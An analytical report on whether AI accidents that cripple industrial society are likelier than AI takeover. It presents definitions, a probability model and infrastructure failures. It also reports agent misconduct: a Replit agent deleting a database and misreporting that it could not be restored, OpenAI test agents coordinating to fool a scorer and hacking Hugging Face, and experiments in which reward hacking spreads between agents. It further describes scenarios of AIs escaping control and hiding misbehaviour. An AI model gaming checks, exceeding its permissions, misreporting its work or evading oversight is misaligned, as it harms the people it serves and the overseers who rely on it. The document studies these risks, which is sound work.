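# AI accidents that set civilisation back without causing extinction

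## What counts as an accident, a setback and a halt to AI

Writers on the worst that artificial intelligence (AI) could do have mostly worried about human extinction and about a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A third possibility is an AI accident that wrecks so much of industrial society that nobody can go on building AI, but that many or most people survive. Some people think such a setback is the most likely of the three.

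In a hypothetical case, AI agents from a handful of suppliers balance the electricity grids, book freight and clear payments in most rich countries. A fault they share makes them fail in the same week. Surges burn out large transformers, and the factories that could replace them have no power, so the grids stay down for more than a year. Chip plants lose their electricity and then their suppliers. Many people die from lack of clean water and medicine, but billions live, and nobody can train an advanced AI model. All of this happens without any person intending it or any AI system trying to seize power.

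### Accident, misuse and misalignment

People usually sort AI disasters by who wanted them. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives the common version. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, error caused an outcome that nobody in power wanted.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) look instead at what the AI knows. They call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include even a bias absorbed in training. A system that makes a mistake does not know that its outputs will do harm. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They also describe structural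 risks, which arise between several people, organisations or AI systems and which no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

The blackout in the invented example is partly a mistake and partly structural, and Shah and colleagues leave both categories outside the scope of their paper. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, though they concede this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. This is a serious objection to fearing accidents most. But they define a mistake narrowly, as a short run of outputs from an AI system that directly causes harm. A failure that spreads through many interacting systems would often count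 as a structural risk, and they give no similarly reassuring estimate for those risks.

Comparing setbacks with takeovers requires a wider term than "mistake". Here, "AI accident" means serious harm from an AI system, where no person intended the harm and the AI did not cause it as part of a planned bid for power. This includes some misaligned behaviour. For example, an agent causes an accident if it knowingly breaks a rule to finish its task and crashes a control system in the process. If it crashes the same system as a step towards overpowering the people in charge of it, that is an attempted takeover.

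Many people in AI safety use "accident" even more broadly, for any disaster that an unaligned AI causes against its makers' wishes, including a takeover. A forum post titled *Proposal* recommended this usage, suggesting that people who are asked whether they mean misuse should say no, they mean accident risk. One sympathetic reader cautioned that "accident" suggests something strayed from a safe default path, whereas the reader thought bad outcomes were the default.

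The AI researcher David Krueger dislikes the word "accident" for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that it makes an obvious and neglected danger sound unpredictable, and so excuses the people who built the technology. He thinks "misuse" also misleads, because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, in his view, are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI (the "x-risk" of the title) is structural in this way, like climate change.

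Several people who replied to Krueger heard the word "accident" differently. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, said that everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and people still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if nobody were at fault. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep the word because newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI catastrophe must be about bad actors, and go on assuming it after many corrections. Rob Bensinger thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor.

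Much of this disagreement is about blame, which this report doesn't need to settle. An event can be an accident even if a grossly negligent company caused it. How broadly the word is used matters more. If every takeover by a misaligned AI counts as an accident, then accidents are by definition at least as likely as such takeovers, and comparing their likelihood is uninformative. This report therefore uses "accident" in the narrower sense.

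No definition will classify every case. Grace imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI strategist that will save his firm, while suspecting that systems like it will control everything in a few hundred years. In a way, Bob misuses the technology. The AI's values are also misaligned, and for the legislators who left the choice to Bob, the result may well be an accident. This future is not a setback, because it involves no sudden failure or loss of technology.

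### From disruption to extinction

A setback is a loss of technological capacity that humanity survives but that is large enough to stop frontier AI development (the training of the most capable models) for years or longer. This definition covers a wide range of disasters in the middle of the severity scale.

| Outcome | What people lose | Whether it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Some services, for days or months; AI development continues | Yes |
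| Setback | Enough power, industry or skill to stop frontier AI | Usually, after years or generations |
| Collapse (a severe setback) | Most large-scale industry, trade and government | Uncertain |
| Permanent stagnation | Advanced technology | Never |
| Extinction | Everything | Never |

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately set this threshold below extinction, at a level of harm that could justify drastic preventive measures even to people who dislike them. A setback can fall short of the threshold. A halt to AI also need not coincide with devastation, since the loss of a few chip plants and the firms that equip them might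 stop frontier AI for years while most of the economy carried on, and a plague could kill 15 per cent of humanity without damaging the chip plants. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, notes that "global catastrophic risk", the usual term for disasters of this kind, has no single precise definition.

The most severe outcomes are existential catastrophes, which Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives intact but stuck in a terrible form. A collapse belongs in this class only if it is permanent. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described unrecoverable collapse as a catastrophe that ruins the environment as well as civilisation, so that people remain foragers for ever and can never rebuild.

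But nobody standing in the ruins could know whether it would last. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works through this difficulty. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, people can never be sure at the time that one has happened. She leans towards a definition in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value given that event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value given immediate, painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

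E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She wants E(C) to reflect only what C would cause. An event that merely reveals how bad things already were does not count.

The formula gives a rough test for setbacks. Suppose that after a setback people have a probability r of rebuilding a civilisation with prospects as good as before, and that failing to rebuild is as bad as extinction. The setback then destroys a share 1 − r of what extinction would destroy. With α at 50 per cent, it is an existential catastrophe only if the chance of recovery is below one half, and with α at 90 per cent, only if it is below one in ten. A setback with a nine in ten chance of recovery is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold, though it still destroys a tenth of what extinction would. An outcome need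 not be certain to be permanent to count. Greaves holds that the arrival of a world dictatorship should count even if the dictatorship had a one per cent chance of being overthrown.

### How far back is a setback?

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a stricter term, *catastrophic setback*, for an event that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. In 2026, the threshold is the technology of 1926, when cities had radio and electric light and the transistor was two decades away. MacAskill wanted the term because he worried that a society might survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, collapse afterwards, and have to go through the same dangers again.

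Readers made two objections to the proposal. One reader argued that the 100-year threshold is too high, because a loss of even ten years could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and catastrophes of that size are probably more common. The same reader admitted that a lower threshold would require asking precisely how an event sets people back.

The other objection was that a setback should be measured by whether society falls back past the point at which it had built advanced AI it could trust, not by the number of years lost. A fall of 100 years would leave the solution to aligning superintelligent AI in place if people had found it two centuries earlier, but a fall of two years could be enough to lose it if they had found it only the year before.

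The second objection seems right, and it also applies to accidents that happen before anyone has built such a system. For those accidents, the relevant capability is building frontier AI, which people gained only very recently. A world with the technology of 2010 would have smartphones and antibiotics but could not train a large language model. A setback in the broad sense therefore requires a far smaller fall than one in MacAskill's sense. The two will have very different probabilities, so anyone who gives a figure for "civilisational setback" should say which one they mean.

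### Lost capacity and prohibition

AI development could also stop because people decided to stop it, even if every chip plant still worked. A thought experiment by Bostrom contains both kinds of halt. He supposes that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In the hopeful version, governments ban the materials and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and summary execution. In the grim version, order breaks down and the wars end only when society has declined too far for anyone to build a bomb.

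AI development can halt through prohibition or through lost capacity. Under a prohibition, people who could continue are forbidden to, or choose not to. This lasts only as long as people are willing to enforce it, and a single government can end it by changing its mind. When capacity is lost, the power, chips, people or institutions needed for AI are gone. This kind of halt needs no enforcement and stops reckless developers as well as cautious ones, but people don't learn restraint from it. In Bostrom's story, survivors hand down the knowledge of the bomb, and the danger returns as soon as someone can make sheet glass and generators again. For AI, the danger would return once advanced chips could again be made in quantity.

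A halt is a prohibition if work could restart within months once everybody wanted to resume, and lost capacity if it could not. A prohibition can turn into lost capacity over time. MacAskill sketches a future in which frightening near misses lead to a complete ban on advanced AI while birth rates keep falling. Over centuries, industries close and skills die out. By 2400, only a few hundred million people are left, and they could not make advanced chips even if they tried.

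### Four hard cases

In a defeated takeover, a coalition of AI systems might try to seize control and lose to people and loyal AI systems, in a struggle that destroys most of the world's electricity grids. MacAskill lists this among the ways a catastrophic setback could happen. It is a setback but not an accident, because the AI systems planned the bid for power that caused it. Any estimate needs a separate entry for it, because counting it as an accident would attribute to accidents damage that belongs to takeover, the risk they are being compared with.

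Suppose an AI early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and a government responds with a nuclear strike. The resulting war is an accident even though people gave the order, because they acted on the error and nobody meant to start a war. Whether it is also a setback depends on what the war destroys. The war would not be an accident if leaders wanted one and used the alarm as a pretext. Byrnes put a different case to Krueger, in which two countries each tell a highly capable AI to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes called that neither accident nor misuse, since each system was doing what its generals had asked. A war started by a false alarm also belongs in estimates of nuclear risk, so adding those to estimates of AI accident risk would count it twice.

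An AI system could cause a few hundred deaths and frighten governments into agreeing to stop all frontier development worldwide. This would count as an accident, and also as a warning shot, an event that persuades people a technology is dangerous. The halt would be by prohibition, with the chip plants still standing, so this case adds nothing to the probability of a setback.

*A shutdown that does more harm than the AI did.* An AI agent spreads through company networks and corrupts some records. To contain it, governments cut off data centres and large parts of the internet for weeks. Payments and food distribution fail, and some of the damage is lasting. In this case, a deliberate human decision links the AI to the harm. Greaves discusses a similar problem in defining what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss, since helping a stranger across the road could lead, through a chain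 of events nobody could foresee, to tyranny a century later. One solution she considers is to require that the chain be reasonably predictable. The shutdown meets that requirement because cutting networks is an obvious response to an AI spreading through them. It therefore counts as an accident, and also as a setback if it stops frontier AI for years. Better testing of the agent, the usual remedy, might have prevented the outbreak, but limiting the harm that followed would have required a safer way to disconnect it.

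## The argument that a setback is the likeliest large-scale harm

The argument that a setback is more likely than a takeover is based on timing. AI may become able to wreck the systems people depend on long before it can operate without people. A disaster during that period would also disable AI, because it would still need people to keep it running.

Nobody seems to have published a careful version of the whole argument. The closest statement is *The Virus*, a short story on the forum LessWrong in which nearly every computer with an internet connection burns out overnight. Survivors build a new internet from old machines, but it burns out after two months. Ten years later, the world has factories, newspapers and wars again, but no large network lasts, and technology is stuck at a 1950s level. The author calls such an outcome "quite likely", arguing that AI systems will do harm as soon as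 they can. That is a reason to expect harm early, but not a reason to think a later takeover is less likely. It is also unclear whether the story describes an accident, since someone may have written the virus as a weapon.

The version below is a reconstruction. It joins claims that different people have made, mostly while arguing about something else.

1. AI can damage vital systems before it can live without people.
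2. In that period, AI failures are more likely to be unplanned than to be successful bids for power.
3. Breaking industrial society is much easier than killing everyone.
4. The damage removes what AI itself depends on, so AI development stops.

Therefore a setback is likelier than a takeover.

### Danger before independence

The clearest source for the idea that AI could do enormous damage while it still relies on people is Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the late 2010s. The survey sorts possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose error or intention causes the harm.

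| Stage | The AI's position | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Strong in some domains; cannot improve itself; depends on people | An accident in critical infrastructure; a wrong command to a robot army; a virus that attacks hardware worldwide |
| Young AI | Slightly above human level; improving itself; not yet in control | An AI stages a disaster to get free of its makers; an AI kills people to win world domination |
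| Mature AI | In control of the Earth | An AI consumes everything in pursuit of a trivial goal; two AIs fight a cold war; the AI that runs the world breaks down |

The infrastructure accident belongs to the lowest stage. Turchin and Denkenberger think a large enough failure could end technological civilisation and cause famine, because power, transport and food production increasingly cannot run without computers.

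The two researchers estimate that the probability and seriousness of AI failures peak after the early stage, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power. They doubt that a virus confined to one kind of system could threaten extinction, and the worldwide catastrophe they describe involves malware that someone designed to do maximum damage, which is misuse rather than an accident. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare. The researchers also count both extinction and the end of civilisation as "catastrophe" and leave the relative probabilities to future work, so their classification supports the claim that early damage is possible but not the claim that a setback is the likeliest large-scale harm.

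Today's frontier models don't fit neatly into this scheme. They outperform most people at many tasks but still rely on people to supply their electricity and make their chips. The argument for a setback depends on that reliance, not on how intelligent the AI is. A very capable AI could remain dependent on people for decades, or advances in robotics could end that dependence quickly.

### Blunders and bids for power

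The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) gave an early reason to expect blunders. A misaligned AI may single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal, or its behaviour may serve no consistent goal. He thought the incoherent kind was more likely in practice and compared its dangers to industrial accidents. As a pilot test, he asked eleven scientists to rank 60 living things, organisations and AI models. Some of the scientists ranked them by intelligence and the others by coherence. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

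Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, models from 2025 became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers predicted that future AIs would sometimes cause industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They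 made an exception for badly chosen training goals, where consistent error could come to make up most of the error as models improve.

The forum critic RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model that almost never fails still scores high if its rare failures are random. He argued that a superintelligence that completely dominated humanity could score high too. One of the researchers replied on LessWrong, conceding that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, but maintained that random failures are the better kind to have because an unintended goal would then not carry over between copies of the AI or over time.

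That reply may be right about takeovers, but it creates a problem for the setback argument. A setback requires failures in many places at once, and random errors are the least likely to coincide. If a thousand AI grid controllers each blunder on a different day, engineers can repair one grid with help from the others. A worldwide blackout is much easier to imagine if all the controllers share a fault, which in the experiment's terms is bias. Random errors could still cause a setback if one of them spread from system to system, so the risk depends heavily on how tightly vital systems are linked. Sohl-Dickstein also expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, which would give people time to keep unreliable systems away from anything vital.

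These experiments show something about how AI models fail, but they don't show whether very large accidents would happen more often than successful takeovers. The argument depends on that comparison.

### Why the conclusion does not follow directly

A more defensible claim is that breaking society is easier than killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail among people scattered across the planet. A team from the research organisation RAND, writing in *Scientific American*, found this problem with engineered pathogens. A combination of them could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but the AI would still need a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

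But a takeover doesn't have to kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, which could happen gradually as people hand over more and more decisions, perhaps while they prosper. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a good reason to think a setback more likely than extinction, but not more likely than a takeover.

AI Impacts, a research group, supports the last premise, that AI would stop along with industrial society. Much of the knowledge behind the power grid and chip manufacturing exists only in engineers' minds, so an AI that killed them would destroy the system that sustains it. A blackout would leave most of the engineers alive, so AI development might resume sooner.

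The conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true. The premises describe the period before AI is self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and replace its own power supply, hardware and machines without human labour. If the world gets through that period without a setback, a takeover can still follow. Whether a setback or a takeover is more likely therefore depends on how long the period lasts and how much danger there is during it and after it.

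### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let h be the chance each year of an accident that disables industrial society, w the number of years before AI is self-sufficient, and t the chance of a takeover after that, provided no setback has happened. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through all w years is (1 − h)^w. So

P(setback) = 1 − (1 − h)^w

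P(takeover) = (1 − h)^w × t.

| Yearly accident chance (h) | Years of dependence (w) | Later takeover chance (t) | Setback | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 3 | 10% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 4% | 3 | 10% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 90% | 9.6% | 81.4% |

If dependence lasts ten years and the takeover risk is 10 per cent, a setback is slightly more likely than a takeover. If dependence lasts only three years, a takeover is more than three times as likely as a setback. Someone who thinks three years and ten years are equally likely should put the probability of a setback at 6.3 per cent and that of a takeover at 9.4 per cent.

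There is a general rule behind these results. Write S for the cumulative chance of a setback. The chance of a takeover is then (1 − S) × t, and a setback is likelier when S > (1 − S) × t, which rearranges to

S > t / (1 + t).

If t is 10 per cent, S has to exceed 9.1 per cent. With an accident risk of 1 per cent a year, S would take about nine and a half years to reach that threshold. To exceed it within three years, the yearly risk would have to be above 3.1 per cent. As t approaches 100 per cent, the threshold approaches 50 per cent, which S would take 69 years to reach at 1 per cent a year.

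The model leaves out a good deal:

- It holds h constant. The yearly risk might rise as companies give AI control of more vital systems, or fall as engineers learn from smaller failures.
- It allows no takeover before AI is self-sufficient. An AI might gain lasting control earlier and have people go on doing the physical work, by deceiving, paying or threatening them.
- It ignores failed takeovers, which could do as much damage as any accident.
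- It treats h and t as unrelated. Careless developers would probably raise both, while a frightening minor accident might lead to rules that lower both.
- It stops at the first setback. Suppose people recover from nine in ten setbacks and then face the same odds again. In the ten-year case, the chance that a takeover eventually happens becomes 9.9 per cent, which is above the 9.6 per cent chance that the first period ends in a setback.
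- It compares only probabilities, though a takeover is permanent and most setbacks might not be.

The example shows that someone can accept all four premises and still expect a takeover if they think the period of dependence will be short. Nobody knows h, w or t, so the example can't establish that a setback is the most likely disaster.

### An AI that waits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, think doom is almost certain after that period. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that if the world rushes to build AI smarter than humans, it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" than that it keeps people alive. They regard more survivable scenarios as a distraction.

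They also think a capable AI would wait until it could win. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak summarises the scenario in their book. An AI called Sable manipulates its own training and gets copies of itself out of its makers' control. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. It makes the Earth uninhabitable only later, when it is more intelligent and has robots or nanotechnology.

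An AI would have good reasons to be this patient. AI Impacts notes that an AI could not be confident of rebuilding its whole supply chain without testing every part, so attacking early would mean risking its future on untested skills. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI that cooperates with its owners needn't spend resources on hiding or fighting, and could go on cooperating until it was a fully developed superintelligence.

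Ordinary safety training might even teach AIs to be patient. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs that fake research data and steal money. Their developers train them to stop. The incidents become rare, and an employee shows a worried colleague a chart of the decline as reassurance. But some of the AIs have learned to avoid getting caught, and to look far ahead for a chance to disempower humans permanently. If something like this happened, the yearly accident rate would fall while the later risk of takeover rose. A patient AI would also have reason to keep the power grid working, and might prevent some accidents.

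This is the strongest objection to expecting a setback, but it applies only to AIs that can plan that far ahead. Any system that people connect to something vital can cause an accident, including one far too limited to wait for an opportunity, and a patient AI might be unable to prevent it. Waiting is also risky. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that has only just begun to improve itself is under time pressure, because its owners may switch it off and rival AIs may overtake it. It might act too soon and lose, which would be a failed takeover rather than an accident.

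In the model, patience mostly raises t. Someone who puts t at 95 per cent can consider a setback more likely only if they put its chance at 49 per cent or more. The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore mainly about how likely a takeover is once AI no longer needs people, so evidence about fragile power grids will do little to settle it.

### Disasters without a single cause

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the ways AI could go very badly into five overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, misalignment that leads to loss of control, concentration of power in a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single event is to blame. He gives no probabilities, but he guesses that if the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) turns out badly, it will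 be through a hot mess. He means a disorderly society, whereas Hägele and colleagues use the phrase for inconsistent behaviour by an AI.

In his sample scenario, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. A terrorist group uses AI in a moderate-sized attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The resulting war could easily set civilisation back, but it would not be an AI accident in the narrow sense, because it would be deliberate.

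A setback caused by an accident is not one of Barak's five families, and his other judgements give reasons both to expect one and to doubt it. He expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run, which would make vital systems harder to disable. He also finds Sable's sudden leap in ability less realistic than *AI 2027*, in which each model helps to build a slightly less trustworthy successor, though he thinks that scenario has become less likely too. He thinks current models mostly fail by misreading their task or pursuing it too eagerly, rather than by secretly working towards some other goal. He warns that even these failures could be extremely harmful as people use AI where the stakes are higher. That comes close to the claim that blunders are the main danger while AI still depends on people.

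*Catastrophe through Chaos*, another scenario, describes a similarly chaotic transition, with tensions like those of the Cold War and confusion like that of 1914. Everyone behaves plausibly given their incentives and the time pressure, but society fails to coordinate. The story ends in an irreversible catastrophe, so someone can expect a chaotic transition without expecting that people could recover from it.

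## How an AI accident could disable the systems society depends on

The setback argument assumes that an AI failure could grow large enough to disable industrial society. The best-known account of how small faults grow into large accidents is *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He blamed two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can keep working for weeks when something goes wrong. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such a plant would eventually have a serious accident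 however careful its staff were. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Perrow also thought the usual remedies conflict, because complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict procedures set in advance. Extra safety devices also add parts, which creates more interactions. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people had done dangerous work for years with few serious accidents, and credited that record to training, redundancy and a habit of reporting mistakes.

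AI agents would probably make control rooms more complex, because the agents' developers cannot fully explain what they do, and more tightly coupled, because the agents act faster than people can check. But they might also notice faults that tired operators miss, so the net effect on safety is uncertain.

### Shared faults and cascades

Backups only help if they fail separately. Suppose a system has n controllers, each with a probability p of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ. Reliability engineers often correct this with a "beta factor", β, the share of failures that come from a common cause and hit every controller at once:

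P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If a controller has a one in a thousand chance of failing, two independent controllers will both fail one time in a million. But if a tenth of failures have a common cause that disables every controller at once, both will fail about one time in 10,000, and adding eight more controllers barely improves on that. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how many grid operators, banks and freight companies rely on the same AI model. Copies of a model have the same blind spots, and they may all receive a faulty update on the same day.

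A failure can also spread between systems that share no parts. Mobile phone masts run on batteries for a few hours after the power goes off, and engineers need communications to restart a grid. Shops need both power and communications to take card payments, and a supermarket without deliveries has a few days of food. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed in 2010 that two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly after damage that either would have survived alone.

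### Three failures and how they ended

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working at 2.14 in the afternoon and that the operators had not noticed. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. If the operators had understood the situation, they could have relieved the strain by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron. Just before 4.06 another major line failed, and over the next seven minutes the failure spread as far as New York and Ontario and more than 500 generating units shut down.

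The cascade ended because the surges weakened with distance, denser parts of the network absorbed them, and some areas broke away with enough generation to meet their own demand. Automatic relays had disconnected most of the lines and power stations before they were damaged, so engineers had working equipment to restart. Some parts of the United States still waited four days for power, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

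The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much faster. US regulators traced it to a fund that used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when traders were already nervous. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent on the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and buyers came back. Some shares kept falling, and a few sold for a cent. Most prices had recovered by 3 o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

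The failure on 19 July 2024 is the closest of the three to what people fear from AI. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, in many cases every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, which Microsoft put at less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres around the world. The fault reached only computers that ran CrowdStrike's software on Windows and were online to receive the update, and it did not spread from one machine to another. Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 97 per cent of the affected machines were working again within six days. Delta Air Lines took five days to recover and cancelled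 about 7,000 flights.

The longest of these recoveries took a little over a week, whereas a setback lasts for years. All three systems recovered quickly because the fault left most equipment intact and something outside the failing system still worked, such as a neighbouring grid, an exchange's trading rule or the 99 per cent of Windows computers that were unaffected. An AI accident would have to remove those advantages to cause a setback.

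### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known accidents involving AI agents have been much smaller. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent that the investor Jason Lemkin was testing deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has since documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many more may be unreported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two incidents from May and June 2026, one involving RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal, as examples of the risk that companies report too little.

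The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

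Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and noticed that a shared service for installing software contained traces of other agents. On 8 July one of them used the service to leave a message. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they organised large projects to fool the program. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances but might help the group.

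On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents hoped to find clues there about the scorer, and the next day they broke into the platform's servers. More than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. It was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag.

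Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, according to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice on 4 July, when heavy agent activity knocked out the shared software service. The security team rebuilt the service, incidentally wiping an older message board, but the managers in charge did not understand what the agents had been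 using the board for. Agents set up a new board on the day the service came back.

This was an accident in the sense used here, since no person intended it and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power. It is also a clear example of correlated failure, because agents with the same training met the same kind of obstacle and reacted in the same way. Most of the agents ran on one internal model, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

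It is harder to tell how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have done more to gather agents prone to misbehave than to corrupt well-behaved ones. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on often unreliable AI models for much of the reading, and OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry.

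The incident was far from a civilisational disaster. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products' availability. Nothing the agents attacked controlled physical equipment. They also had a reason to keep Hugging Face running, because they could learn nothing about the scorer from a wrecked server. The delay in discovering the attack should worry people who run power grids, because the agents worked together for days and the company that ran them found out almost a week after the attack was over.

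### Cheating that spreads

A controlled experiment can distinguish agents influencing each other from agents sharing the same inclination. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

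| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats copied them, perhaps because even a rejected cheat showed them a method that worked. Agents also needed little prompting to start cheating. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

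Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These results partly answer the objection that random AI errors would rarely coincide. In Vaid's networks, one agent's lapse can spread to hundreds of others without any change to the model, and testing agents one at a time would miss this.

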